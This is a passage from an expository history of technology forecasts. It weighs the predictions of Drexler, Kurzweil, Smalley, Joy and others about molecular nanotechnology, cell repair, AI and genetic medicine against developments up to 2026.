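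Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded*, distinguished people who think language models have passed the Turing test and are therefore intelligent, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who think they haven't passed. Only a session held under the bet's own rules counts towards the bet, and as of December 2026 neither Kurzweil nor Kapor appears to have conceded. Kurzweil needs a computer to pass once before the deadline, but the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to hold more than two sessions before a final one in 2029, so the bet could easily stay open until then.

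## Nanotechnology first: from assemblers to AI and cell repair

Moravec expected ordinary chips to supply the computing power for human-level AI. K. Eric Drexler started with assemblers, which he thought would build computers far smaller and faster than any chip. He expected these computers to run AI at enormous speed, and the AI to design machines that could repair the human body cell by cell. On this view, people who wanted very fast AI or a cure for ageing had good reason to work on molecular nanotechnology first.

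### Drexler's chain

Drexler made the argument in his 1986 book, but he had presented much of it a year earlier in a talk at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985) is the text of that talk. His audience was interested in cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

Assemblers would lead to nanocomputers because they could build circuits in three dimensions with every atom in its intended place. Chipmakers print flat patterns and cannot avoid molecular-scale flaws. In a talk, Drexler estimated how much smaller a computer could become.

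- Chips of a few years earlier had lines about three microns wide. (A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre.)
- A mechanical nanocomputer would send signals by pushing and pulling rods of carbon atoms about 0.0003 microns thick, or 10,000 times thinner.
- Shrinking a device 10,000-fold in all three dimensions reduces its volume by 10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000, or a trillion.

On this basis, a processor like the one in the Apple Macintosh would fit in less than a thousandth of a cubic micron. A bacterium has room for about a thousand such processors, and a human cell for about a million. Drexler offered this mechanical design as a lower bound, because quantum effects made the limits of tiny electronic circuits hard to work out.

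The next step in the sequence is from nanocomputers to AI. In his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined intelligent machines assembled from trillions of microscopic processors working in parallel. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has published a list of capabilities claimed for molecular manufacturing, including computers that perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt and compact machines that perform 10²¹ instructions per second. One such machine would match the computing power of ten million human brains by Moravec's estimate, or 50,000 by Kurzweil's higher estimate of the brain's power. It would draw 100,000 watts, and the list also includes a way to cool a sugar-lump-sized system of that power.

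Drexler thought AI could advance without any of this. In 1985 he expected computer-aided design, robotics and what he called automated engineering to start cutting development times drastically in about twenty years, give or take ten, with "no fundamentally new kinds of hardware". Better design software would then bring assemblers sooner, assemblers would make better computers, and better computers would speed up the software, so the chain is partly a loop. He told his audience that by the time of cell repair machines, automated engineers would work about a million times faster than human ones, a speed at which a year of engineering takes about half a minute.

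He based the factor of a million on a physical comparison between nerves and electronics, so it is an estimate of how fast a design program could run, but not of when someone would write one. Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts also left that question open.

The link between nanocomputers and cell repair is much closer. Cells already build themselves without computers, so Drexler had to explain why repair machines would need computers. He said that a growing cell has a fairly simple task, since it takes in chemicals and follows a fixed program, whereas a repair machine has to recognise a complicated pattern of damaged molecules and decide how to respond. He allowed that some useful repairs would require less, but general cell repair would need computers on site.

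Those computers had to fit inside a cell, which has a volume of about a thousand cubic microns. Drexler thought a molecular "tape" could store one bit in 0.02 cubic nanometres. The DNA in a human cell carries roughly 12 billion bits, so a full copy would occupy about a quarter of a cubic micron. In the book he set aside two cubic microns for a central database that could identify any human protein and record the position of every large molecule in the cell. Perhaps thousands of smaller devices, each with its own simple computer, would do the cutting and rebuilding.

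Drexler found a natural precedent for each part of cell repair. White blood cells move through tissue, viruses enter cells, antibodies recognise particular molecules, digestive enzymes take molecules apart, and a dividing cell builds every molecule it contains. Bacteria build a new cell in tens of minutes and mammals in a few hours. He inferred that repair machinery filling a few per cent of a cell could finish even extensive repairs within days or weeks.

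Repair machines could also do some things that cells cannot. If one in every million letters of a cell's DNA had mutated, a machine could compare the same stretch of DNA from three cells and change any letter that disagreed with the other two. This would fail only where two of the three had mutated at the same spot, which Drexler put at about one chance in a million million per letter. With five cells, the chance falls to about one in a million million million. The calculation assumes that mutations strike each cell independently. Drexler also recognised that no machine could restore a memory if a stroke had destroyed the brain structures that held it.

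In this last part of the chain, Drexler expected the earliest repair machines to correct a single kind of fault, such as an enzyme deficiency or one form of DNA damage. More general machines would follow soon afterwards because AI would design them. He also expected AI to help biologists catalogue the hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecule in the body. The natural precedents are good evidence that each operation is possible, but much weaker evidence that anyone could coordinate thousands of devices inside a living cell, a problem Drexler's schedule relied on AI to solve quickly.

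### Five researchers give dates

In 1993, according to Elon University's database of predictions, Drexler expected trends in miniaturisation to bring devices down to molecular size around 2015, when a million of the supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket. In August 1995 Wired magazine published his dates for the assembler, the nanocomputer and cell repair, along with forecasts from four other researchers: Robert Birge, a chemist who worked on protein-based computer memories; Donald Brenner, a materials scientist who simulated molecules; J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist; and Richard Smalley of Rice University, a year before his Nobel Prize.

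| | Assembler | Nanocomputer | Cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birge | 2005 | 2040 | 2030 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2040 | 2035 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2010 | 2050 |
| Smalley | 2000 | 2100 | 2010 |
| Average | 2011 | 2041 | 2029 |

Each average is the column's total divided by five. The assembler dates total 10,055, the nanocomputer dates 10,207 and the cell repair dates 10,143.

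Drexler's three dates follow the order of his own chain and span only three years. Human engineers could hardly get from the first assembler to cell repair in that time. Engineers who worked a million times faster would finish thirty years of design in about sixteen minutes, leaving most of the three years for building and testing. Hall also put nanocomputers before cell repair, but forty years before, so he evidently did not expect nanocomputers to advance medicine so quickly.

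The averages put cell repair twelve years before nanocomputers, the reverse of Drexler's order. With only five guesses, Smalley's date of 2100 for nanocomputers shifts the average a long way. Without him, the averages are 2027 for nanocomputers and 2033 for cell repair, which is Drexler's order. But the disagreement with Drexler was real, even if the averages exaggerate it. Birge and Brenner, like Smalley, expected cell repair first, and the median dates of all five are 2030 for cell repair and 2040 for nanocomputers.

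The disagreement may have been partly about what "cell repair" meant. If it meant correcting one kind of fault, there was no reason to think it needed a computer inside the cell, and Drexler would have agreed. But he usually meant repairing any damage at all, and anyone who expected that before nanocomputers would have had to reject his argument. We can't tell from the dates alone which meaning the three had in mind.

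### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Of the five, Smalley gave the earliest date for the assembler, 2000. Six years after making that prediction, he asked in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear, and replied, "The simple answer is never."

Smalley may have changed his mind, or he may have meant something different by "assembler" in 1995. He knew Drexler's version, since he later said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. But his other dates make little sense if he expected that device in 2000, because Drexler's assembler could build a nanocomputer, and Smalley put the nanocomputer a century later. It seems more likely that he meant some limited tool for arranging atoms or molecules, though this is an inference from one row of a table, which he could have filled in quickly. By August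 2001, his opposition was familiar. Hal Finney, who emailed excerpts from the article to other enthusiasts, remarked that it held little new for anyone who knew Smalley's criticisms.

Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom must also control the atoms around it, because the electrons that hold an atom in place respond to all the others nearby. He supposed that the machine would need a separate arm for each atom. The arms would be made of atoms too, so they could not all fit in the reaction space, which is about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that the atom would bond to the arm carrying it, and the arm would often be unable to release it in the right spot.

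Drexler answered in an open letter. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), a feature in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, printed it with three more letters between him and Smalley. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. He wrote that an assembler would handle whole molecules and, like an enzyme, would not need fingers for each atom. Atoms in a reacting molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so their stickiness helps hold them in place.

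*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the ribosome builds precise molecules without a problem of fat or sticky fingers. If these were fundamental obstacles, as Smalley had written, ribosomes could not work. Some reactions will certainly fail because the tool sticks to its load, but that does not rule out all the others.

Smalley conceded that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, then raised a better objection by asking what it could make. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and life has never used them to make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He argued that assemblers that worked like enzymes could not build most of modern technology, while any that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. He asked Drexler to describe that chemistry.

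*Nanotechnology Critique* (1990) had already raised the related difficulty that no protein does everything an assembler would have to do. Proteins show that nature uses molecular machines, but almost every protein has a single purpose, and a cell needs nearly all its machinery to make and regulate it.

In his second letter, Drexler described a system more like a factory than a cell, with no enzymes or swarms of self-copying robots. Conveyors would carry molecules to computer-controlled positioning devices, which would press them together at chosen points, and larger devices would join small parts into bigger ones. He called this kind of chemistry mechanosynthesis. When chemists mix molecules in a liquid, the molecules collide at random, and many collisions produce the wrong result. A machine that controls where molecules meet would prevent most unwanted reactions. It would also hold the molecules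 in the best position while their natural vibration brought them together more than a trillion times a second. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer.

Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, just as you cannot make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. The atoms have to move along a particular path, and the tip of the arm would need to be a complicated structure, much like an enzyme, to guide them. He had seen no convincing argument that the list of reactions that would work reliably was anything but "a very, very short list".

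The Foresight Institute continued to defend Drexler's case. *Is the Revolution Real?*, its account of the debate, cites work from 1984 showing that many enzymes function in organic solvents without water, and notes that some act on vapours with no liquid at all, so Smalley's claim that enzymes need water was wrong. The institute also described a reaction that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and a colleague had studied using quantum chemistry. In this reaction, a tool carries a carbon atom to a diamond surface, bonds it there, twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two bonds with the atom, and pulls away to break the other.

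That calculation directly answered the sticky fingers problem, but it covered only one reaction, which nobody had carried out in a laboratory. A factory of the kind Drexler described would need many reactions, each reliable enough to repeat billions of times, along with tools to perform them and a way to make the tools. Drexler won the argument over whether molecular machines could do precise chemistry at all, but only experiments could settle Smalley's question about the length of the list.

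Scepticism about the gap between designing molecular machines and building them was already ten years old by then. *Nanotech Engines of Hyperbole*, written seven years after Drexler's book, describes him and a collaborator designing a molecular robot arm on a computer screen. Sceptical chemists admitted that the simulated bearings and gears would work if somebody could push the atoms into place. The author then looked for laboratories where anyone was doing this.

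### Hard machines and soft ones

Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, made a different criticism, that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from biology. Jones studied soft matter, which includes polymers, gels, membranes and other materials that bend and rearrange themselves at room temperature. He made the argument in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and in an essay for the same 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum that carried Nordmann's attack on trend forecasting.

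Drexler reasoned that if evolution could make working machines out of floppy protein, engineers would do far better with diamond, much as they had replaced bone and leather with steel. Jones replied that physics is different at the scale of a molecule in warm water. Surrounding molecules constantly jostle everything (Brownian motion), surfaces stick strongly to one another, and water resists movement as treacle would resist a swimmer. Biological machines depend on these conditions. Protein chains fold because jostling moves them through many shapes and stickiness holds them in the right one. Many molecular motors work by changing shape when a fuel molecule binds to them. On this account, softness is part of why cells work, so the success of soft machines is poor evidence that stiff ones would do better.

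Jones also listed practical problems for machines made of diamond. The surface of a very small piece of diamond may rearrange into something more like graphite. Gears with parts a few atoms wide have to mesh while heat shakes them. Tiny machines have a lot of surface for their volume, so friction could waste much of their energy as heat. A factory that works in a vacuum has to let in raw materials while keeping out every stray molecule of water and oxygen.

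These objections do not prove that such machines are impossible, and Jones did not claim they did. Drexler had considered heat in 1986. He pointed out that some cells copy DNA with fewer than one error in 100 billion operations, despite constant vibration, because they proofread the copy. He also had a reasonable answer to the point about treacle, since his later factories contained no water. But the less his designs resembled cells, the less he could use cells as evidence. The case that hard, dry machines could assemble molecules, as soft, wet ribosomes do, rested on calculation.

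This seems a more serious problem for the forecasts than anything in Smalley's article. Smalley said that assemblers would never exist, a claim that one working example would refute. Jones gave reasons to expect slow progress, with early successes that looked more like biology than like Drexler's gears and conveyors.

### What happened to the word

Pescovitz, in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* (1997), defined nanotechnology for newspaper readers as building useful structures by positioning individual atoms, and reported that practical applications were scarce. Within a few years, most people meant something else by the word. The United States set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and defined the field to include almost any research on matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size, including fine powders, coatings, carbon nanotubes and the smaller features of ordinary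 chips.

In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) blames scientists and engineers for much of the confusion about nanotechnology, because they used one name for both a field that might improve the world and one that might remake or destroy it. Edge's *Molecular Manufacturing* calls nanotechnology in the diluted sense "largely a marketing gimmick". Drexler, who had introduced the term in the mid-1980s for work based on assemblers, gave it up and began to call his goal "molecular manufacturing".

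Funding was at stake in the definition. According to the Foresight Institute, the initiative spent billions of dollars but directly allocated none of it to molecular manufacturing, and none of about two dozen presentations at its 2003 conference discussed the subject. The institute accused Smalley of dismissing assemblers because he feared that talk of their dangers would threaten research funds, including his own. Baum also reported that Smalley worried about public support, though his motives don't affect whether his chemistry was right.

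The lack of funding makes it harder to judge the dates. Drexler described molecular manufacturing as an engineering project that needed a coordinated effort, and nobody mounted one on the scale he wanted. His supporters can therefore say the forecast failed because governments did not pay for the work, and they may be right. But Drexler also wrote in 1986 that assemblers were almost inevitable, because each step would bring immediate rewards and competition would drive development. If he was right about that, the work should have depended much less on a special programme. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and still expected the technology by the 2020s.

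Drexler twice asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. Congress had one carried out, and the US National Research Council published it in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, its assessment of the national nanotechnology initiative. The reviewers concluded that the possible performance of molecular manufacturing systems could be calculated in theory, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems would eventually manage, their speed, efficiency and error rates, or which line of research would lead to them. They did not declare molecular manufacturing impossible, and the council recommended funding experiments to test the theoretical models.

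This was a fair summary of the evidence. If nobody could predict what the machines would be able to do or how to develop them, writers had no sound basis for dating them to within a few years.

### Molecular machines by 2026

Nobody has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described. All five of the dates in Wired have passed, Smalley's by twenty-six years and Brenner's by one. Drexler's earlier estimate of ten to fifty years from 1986 runs until 2036, and his Wired date of 2015 is almost exactly in the middle of that range.

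Chemists have made real molecular machines, and Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecules with moving parts. The nearest thing to an assembler may be a device that David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported in 2013. A ring-shaped molecule travels along a molecular rod, picks up three amino acids in order, and joins them into a short chain. Adding each one takes about twelve hours. A ribosome adds fifteen to twenty a second, nearly a million times faster. The chemists also had to build the sequence into the rod beforehand, whereas a ribosome can translate any messenger RNA a cell supplies.

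DNA has proved a more versatile building material. Since 2006 researchers have been able to fold a long strand into almost any small shape by adding short strands that pin it in place, a technique called DNA origami. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA platform with an arm that electric fields can swing to a chosen position within milliseconds. Other groups have made rotating motors, and structures that assemble copies of themselves from parts the researchers supply. These devices are soft, work in liquid and rely on random motion to assemble, much as Jones would have expected. They can hold and move molecules, but they do not make diamond or metal parts.

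The most precise work relies on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which positions a needle to within a fraction of an atom's width. Drexler learned of it in 1982. He later told his Lake Tahoe audience that he had deliberately kept quiet about it because he feared a shortcut to a dangerous technology. In 1989 researchers at IBM used one to write the company's initials in xenon atoms. In 2003, the year of the letters to Smalley, a group in Japan used the tip of a related microscope to lift a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical force alone. The experiment gave modest support to Drexler's position.

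Engineers now use needles of this kind to make working devices. They remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, let phosphorus attach at the bare spots, and bury the result under more silicon. In December 2025 Silicon Quantum Computing, an Australian company, reported a quantum processor made from phosphorus atoms in this way, with eleven qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. But the needle works on a flat surface and mostly on a few atoms at a time, and much of the rest of the process is ordinary chemistry. As Smalley predicted, the list of reactions carried out by positioning atoms mechanically is still short after more than twenty years. That may reflect the difficulty of the chemistry, the small number of people working on it, or both.

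Progress has been much faster at the start of Drexler's route, the design of proteins. He was right that design would be easier than predicting how natural proteins fold. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature. Reliable prediction of natural proteins came only in 2020, with AlphaFold, an AI program from Google DeepMind. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's developers. Designers now routinely use AI running on ordinary chips to speed up molecular engineering, so this part of the loop works as Drexler described in 1985. Nobody has yet used designed proteins to build the tougher machines that come next on his route.

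Nanocomputers in Drexler's sense do not exist. Chipmakers kept printing smaller circuits, and the finest wires on a chip are now roughly ten nanometres wide, about 300 times narrower than the lines he described in 1985, whereas he had wanted a factor of 10,000. A pocket cannot yet hold his million supercomputers. A good phone performs a few trillion calculations per second, equivalent to some dozens of the fastest machine of mid-1993, which performed about 6 × 10¹⁰. The best AI chips perform up to about 10¹³ simple operations per second per watt, a thousandth of the figure claimed for molecular manufacturing, but this was enough to run the AI that Drexler's readers had hoped nanocomputers would make possible.

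General cell repair does not exist, but doctors have begun making the narrow kind of repair that Drexler expected first. In 2025 Kiran Musunuru, Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and their colleagues in Philadelphia treated a baby with a severe enzyme deficiency by correcting one faulty letter of DNA in his liver cells. They designed the treatment for him alone, within about six months of his birth. Tiny droplets of fat carried it into the cells, and such droplets count as nanotechnology in the broad sense that Drexler disliked. An engineered protein guided by a strand of RNA edited the DNA, and it needed no computer inside the cell. If Birge, Brenner and Smalley meant this sort of repair in 1995, they were right to expect it before the nanocomputer.

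## Genetics, then nanotechnology, then AI: Kurzweil's three revolutions

Ray Kurzweil expected medicine to change before the molecular machines that Drexler hoped would transform it arrived, through tools that biologists already had. In *The Singularity Is Near* he described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). By "robotics" he chiefly meant human-level AI, with or without a body. He gave each revolution a decade, so readers can now check most of the scheme.

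### What each revolution would do

In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil wrote that the genetic revolution had already begun and would peak in the 2010s. By then doctors would be able to overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically. RNA interference, which silences a gene by destroying the messages a cell makes from it, would turn harmful genes off, and gene therapy would add useful ones. Biologists would also turn a patient's skin cells into young heart cells and send them through the bloodstream to replace the old ones.

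Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s. Its most important product would be the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell that could destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and reverse ageing. His favourite example was a design for artificial red blood cells by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas. A person who replaced a tenth of their red blood cells with these could supposedly sit at the bottom of a swimming pool for four hours without breathing. Tabletop machines would make almost any product out of cheap raw materials.

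AI would reach the human level by the end of the 2020s and then improve its own design, leading to the Singularity in 2045.

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) gave narrower dates. He expected the full effects of genetics by 2020, the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology around 2025, and human-level AI in 2029. He also wrote that nanotechnology would lag about a decade behind biotechnology, which suggests a date around 2030 rather than 2025.

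### Order and dependence in the scheme

Kurzweil did not go nearly as far as claiming that genetics makes nanotechnology possible and nanotechnology makes AI possible, though GNR is easy to read that way.

Kurzweil put genetics first because cells already contain working molecular machinery, which biologists were learning to adjust. He put nanotechnology second because he thought biology could be improved only so far, and he cited Moravec's remark that people who improved only their DNA would remain "second-class robots". This is a reason to want nanotechnology after genetics, but it doesn't show that engineers need genetics to develop nanotechnology. Drexler had made that stronger claim, since he planned to build the first molecular machines out of designed proteins.

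Kurzweil took his date for nanotechnology from the trend in miniaturisation. Working parts were shrinking more than fourfold in each dimension every decade, so most electronic parts and many mechanical ones would measure less than 100 nanometres by the 2020s. That trend could have continued without gene sequencing. It also didn't show when engineers would be able to build an assembler. Kurzweil himself wrote that small parts would not be enough, and that engineers still needed three-dimensional structures that could assemble others like themselves.

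Kurzweil did claim a dependence between nanotechnology and AI, and it ran both ways, which he called a question of the chicken and the egg. AI might come first and solve any remaining design problems in building assemblers. Or nanotechnology might come first and provide AI with faster computers, along with nanobots that could scan a living brain in enough detail for engineers to copy its methods. He expected each field to help the other, with nanotechnology a few years ahead. This is a mild form of the convergence view, because neither technology strictly needs the other.

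His other forecasts left nanotechnology with little to do for AI, however. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing by 2020, five years before the breakthroughs in nanotechnology. He expected good models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s, on the strength of improvements in ordinary scanners. The nanobots that were to enter people's brains had a date of about 2030, a year after AI. If all these forecasts had come true, AI would have arrived on time without any help from assemblers or nanobots. (He did expect molecular circuits to replace flat chips, but that is nanotechnology only in the broad sense.)

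Kurzweil also expected each later revolution to protect against the dangers of the one before it. He thought that nanotechnology would eventually provide a complete defence against engineered viruses, and that AI would provide one against self-replicating nanobots. The only defence he could offer against a hostile AI was a more intelligent AI. In this scheme, each danger arrives years before its remedy. He said terrorists could already engineer a virus in 2005, twenty years before he expected the nanotechnology that would stop it.

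He proposed a crash programme for the interval, like the one that built the atomic bomb. Scientists would quickly sequence any new virus, design a drug against it using RNA interference, and manufacture the drug quickly. This proposal came closer to what happened than any of his others about biotechnology.

### Gene sequencing and the law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's confidence about medicine came from what he called the law of accelerating returns. He believed that computing grew at a rising rate as new methods replaced old ones, and that the same pattern applied to everything that handles information. He included biology because genes store information that scientists can read and, increasingly, rewrite.

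Gene sequencing was his main evidence. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he said that reading one base pair, a "letter" of DNA, had cost ten dollars in 1990 and now cost a penny. He described this as halving every year, but a thousandfold fall is about ten halvings, which over fifteen years is one about every eighteen months. If the price had halved every year, it would have reached three hundredths of a cent by 2005.

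Kurzweil's better example was the Human Genome Project. By his account, scientists had sequenced only a ten-thousandth of the genome by 1989, and critics thought the project hopeless. Going from a ten-thousandth to the whole takes a little over thirteen doublings. At one doubling a year, sequencing would finish in 2002 or 2003, and the project announced its completion in April 2003.

Another of Kurzweil's examples was wrong. He often said that scientists had needed fourteen or fifteen years to sequence HIV but only 31 days to sequence the SARS virus. French researchers first described HIV in May 1983, and two teams published its full sequence in January 1985, less than two years later. Sequencing had become much faster by 2003, but by less than he implied.

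Critics asked how Kurzweil could forecast a whole field when nobody can tell which project will succeed. He answered that the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas very accurately, even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. This analogy suits the price of sequencing, which averages over many machines and laboratories, much better than it suits the defeat of heart disease. Gas molecules move more or less independently, so their irregularities cancel out, whereas medical projects face the same obstacles and can all be late together.

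### Joy's warning and Kurzweil's reply

The label GNR, for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, came from Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who wanted much of this research to stop. Joy met Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998 and left with part of the manuscript of Kurzweil's next book. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) described how the book had alarmed him.

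Joy argued that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike earlier weapons, can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ or a self-replicating machine can multiply until nobody can stop it. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities. The new technologies might require only knowledge, so a small group or one person could use them to kill huge numbers of people.

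Joy's dates were close to Kurzweil's. Genetic engineering was already far advanced, with altered genes in more than half of the world's soybeans. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, and intelligent robots were possible by 2030. His date for robots depended more clearly on nanotechnology than Kurzweil's did. Joy had expected chips to stop improving in about 2010, until a physicist told him in 1999 that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. He concluded that progress could continue for another thirty years and produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Engineers did keep improving computers after 2010, but with silicon rather than single-molecule circuits.

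The order of arrival mattered little to Joy's argument, since any one of the three could cause a catastrophe. He rejected the idea of a technological shield. Drexler had proposed a kind of planetary immune system, made of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators, and Joy replied that it might attack the living world itself. He saw giving up research on the most dangerous technologies as the only realistic choice. He cited as a precedent the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international ban of 1972.

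Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, agreed that the dangers were real but objected to Joy's remedy. He remarked that he usually ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. He argued that nanotechnology grew out of miniaturisation across the whole of industry, so nobody could cancel it as a single project. A ban, he said, would deprive patients of cures and drive the work underground, leaving it to the least responsible people. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he called giving up such fields "untenable".

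Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment. Under guidelines the Foresight Institute had proposed, engineers would not build machines able to replicate in the natural environment. They could also make each replicator fetch its instructions from a secure central computer, so that it could not reproduce if cut off.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which Joy cited as a precedent, supports Kurzweil here, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. But Kurzweil's voluntary guidelines have a similar weakness, because they don't restrain people who are unwilling to follow them, and those were the people Joy was worried about.

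Kurzweil was encouraged by the record of computer viruses, which had done far less than a thousandth as much damage as computers had done good. When critics pointed out that computer viruses don't kill anyone, he replied that people would respond much more vigorously to something that did. He may be right, but a vigorous response helps only if there is time for it, and people who die can't be restored from a backup as a computer can.

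In 2005 scientists published the genome of the influenza virus that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and Joy and Kurzweil jointly criticised the decision in the New York Times. By then a laboratory in New York had built a working poliovirus from DNA ordered by post. There has been no known mass murder with an engineered germ since, and nobody has built a self-replicating nanomachine. Of Joy's three dangers, the biological one was the most immediate, as he and Kurzweil had both said.

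### The American government's version

*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report edited by Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation, gave a more official account of convergence. It came out of a workshop held in December 2001 and added a fourth field, cognitive science, to nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology. People soon shortened the list to NBIC.

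Roco and Bainbridge argued that instruments that work at the scale of nanometres are useful in all four fields, because genes, the molecules that carry signals between nerve cells, and the smallest parts of a chip are all that size. They expected the fields to advance together because of these shared tools, and so gave no order of arrival. Roco had been a leading architect of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and the two used "nanotechnology" in its broad official sense, which did not require assemblers.

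The added field also changed the goal. While Kurzweil wanted to understand the brain largely to build AI, the workshop's participants wanted to improve human learning, communication and work. They proposed a "Human Cognome Project" to map the structure and functions of the mind as the genome project had mapped DNA. They treated AI as one part of information technology, and their general argument did not depend on AI surpassing people.

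They expected results within about twenty years, including fast direct connections between brains and machines. By 2023 research groups at Stanford and in San Francisco had achieved impressive partial success, using brain implants to let a handful of patients who could no longer speak produce about 60 to 80 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. Alfred Nordmann, the critic of trend forecasting, wrote a reply for the European Commission in 2004. His expert group preferred technology that helps people think over technology that alters their brains, and wanted social scientists and the public to have a say in the goals.

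### The genetics stage: tools

Sequencing progressed about as well as Kurzweil expected. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome at the centres it funded.

| Date | Cost of one human genome |
|---|---|
| October 2005 | $13.8 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2012 | $7,700 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

Over the whole period the cost halved every thirteen or fourteen months, faster than in the fifteen years before he wrote and close to the yearly halving he claimed. Between 2007 and 2012 it halved about every five months, because new machines could read millions of fragments of DNA at once, but after that it halved only about every two and a half years. In 2025 the American company Ultima Genomics advertised genome sequencing for $80, although that price leaves out many of the expenses in the institute's figures.

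The law of accelerating returns fits the replacement of one sequencing method by another well, but fits the slowdown afterwards less well, since under the law, progress should speed up.

Kurzweil was also right about several of the tools for altering biology. In 2006, a year after his book, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi in Kyoto returned ordinary mouse cells to a state from which they could become almost any type of cell. They did the same with human skin cells in 2007. This was most of the science needed for the rejuvenated organs Kurzweil predicted, but twenty years later, treatments made from such cells were only beginning to reach patients.

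### The genetics stage: treatments

Four kinds of treatment that treat biology as information have gone all the way from an idea to an approved product.

| Treatment | Early proposal or demonstration | First approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gene therapy for an inherited disease | 1972 | 2012 in Europe, 2017 in the United States |
| Vaccine made of messenger RNA | 1990, in mice | 2020 |
| Drug using RNA interference | 1998, in worms | 2018 |
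| Medicine using CRISPR gene editing | 2012 | 2023 |

The delays were about 40, 30, 20 and 11 years. Some of this acceleration is probably real, because later inventors could reuse what earlier ones had learned about getting genetic material into cells. But the list exaggerates the trend, because an idea from 2012 can appear in it only if it took less than fifteen years. The slower ideas from 2012 are missing because they are still in laboratories.

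Gene therapy had the worst setbacks. American doctors treated the first patient in an approved trial in 1990. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer in Philadelphia, died after a violent immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. A few years later, a French trial cured several children of a severe immune deficiency but gave some of them leukaemia, because the inserted gene had landed beside another that promotes cancer. The field was still recovering in 2005, when Kurzweil wrote that new methods had overcome the problem of placing genes precisely.

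Kurzweil's forecasts did best on the Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists released the sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020, the American company Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received the vaccine in March. British and American regulators authorised messenger RNA vaccines in December. This was very nearly the emergency system he had proposed, except that it used messenger RNA instead of RNA interference, and it came in 2020, the year he had named for the full effects of the genetic revolution.

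Kurzweil later slightly overstated AI's role in developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that Moderna had used AI to sort through several billion possibilities in simulated trials lasting two days. The design took two days mainly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and already knew which protein to copy and how to hold it in shape. The trial that showed the vaccine worked had about 30,000 human volunteers and produced a result in about four months, from late July to November 2020.

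His forecasts of particular products were less accurate. He wrote in 2006 that a chip under the skin that would release insulin as needed might be on sale by 2008. In 2016, American regulators approved the first device to adjust insulin automatically, a pump worn outside the body. He also wrote that a gene therapy for high blood pressure in the lungs, from a company he was involved with, had cured animals and was about to enter human trials, but no regulator has approved it.

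### The genetics stage: longer lives

Kurzweil made one forecast about ageing precise enough to test. In Scientific American in 2006, he predicted that within fifteen years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Enthusiasts call this "longevity escape velocity", because someone who gained a year for every year they lived would never get closer to death from age or disease.

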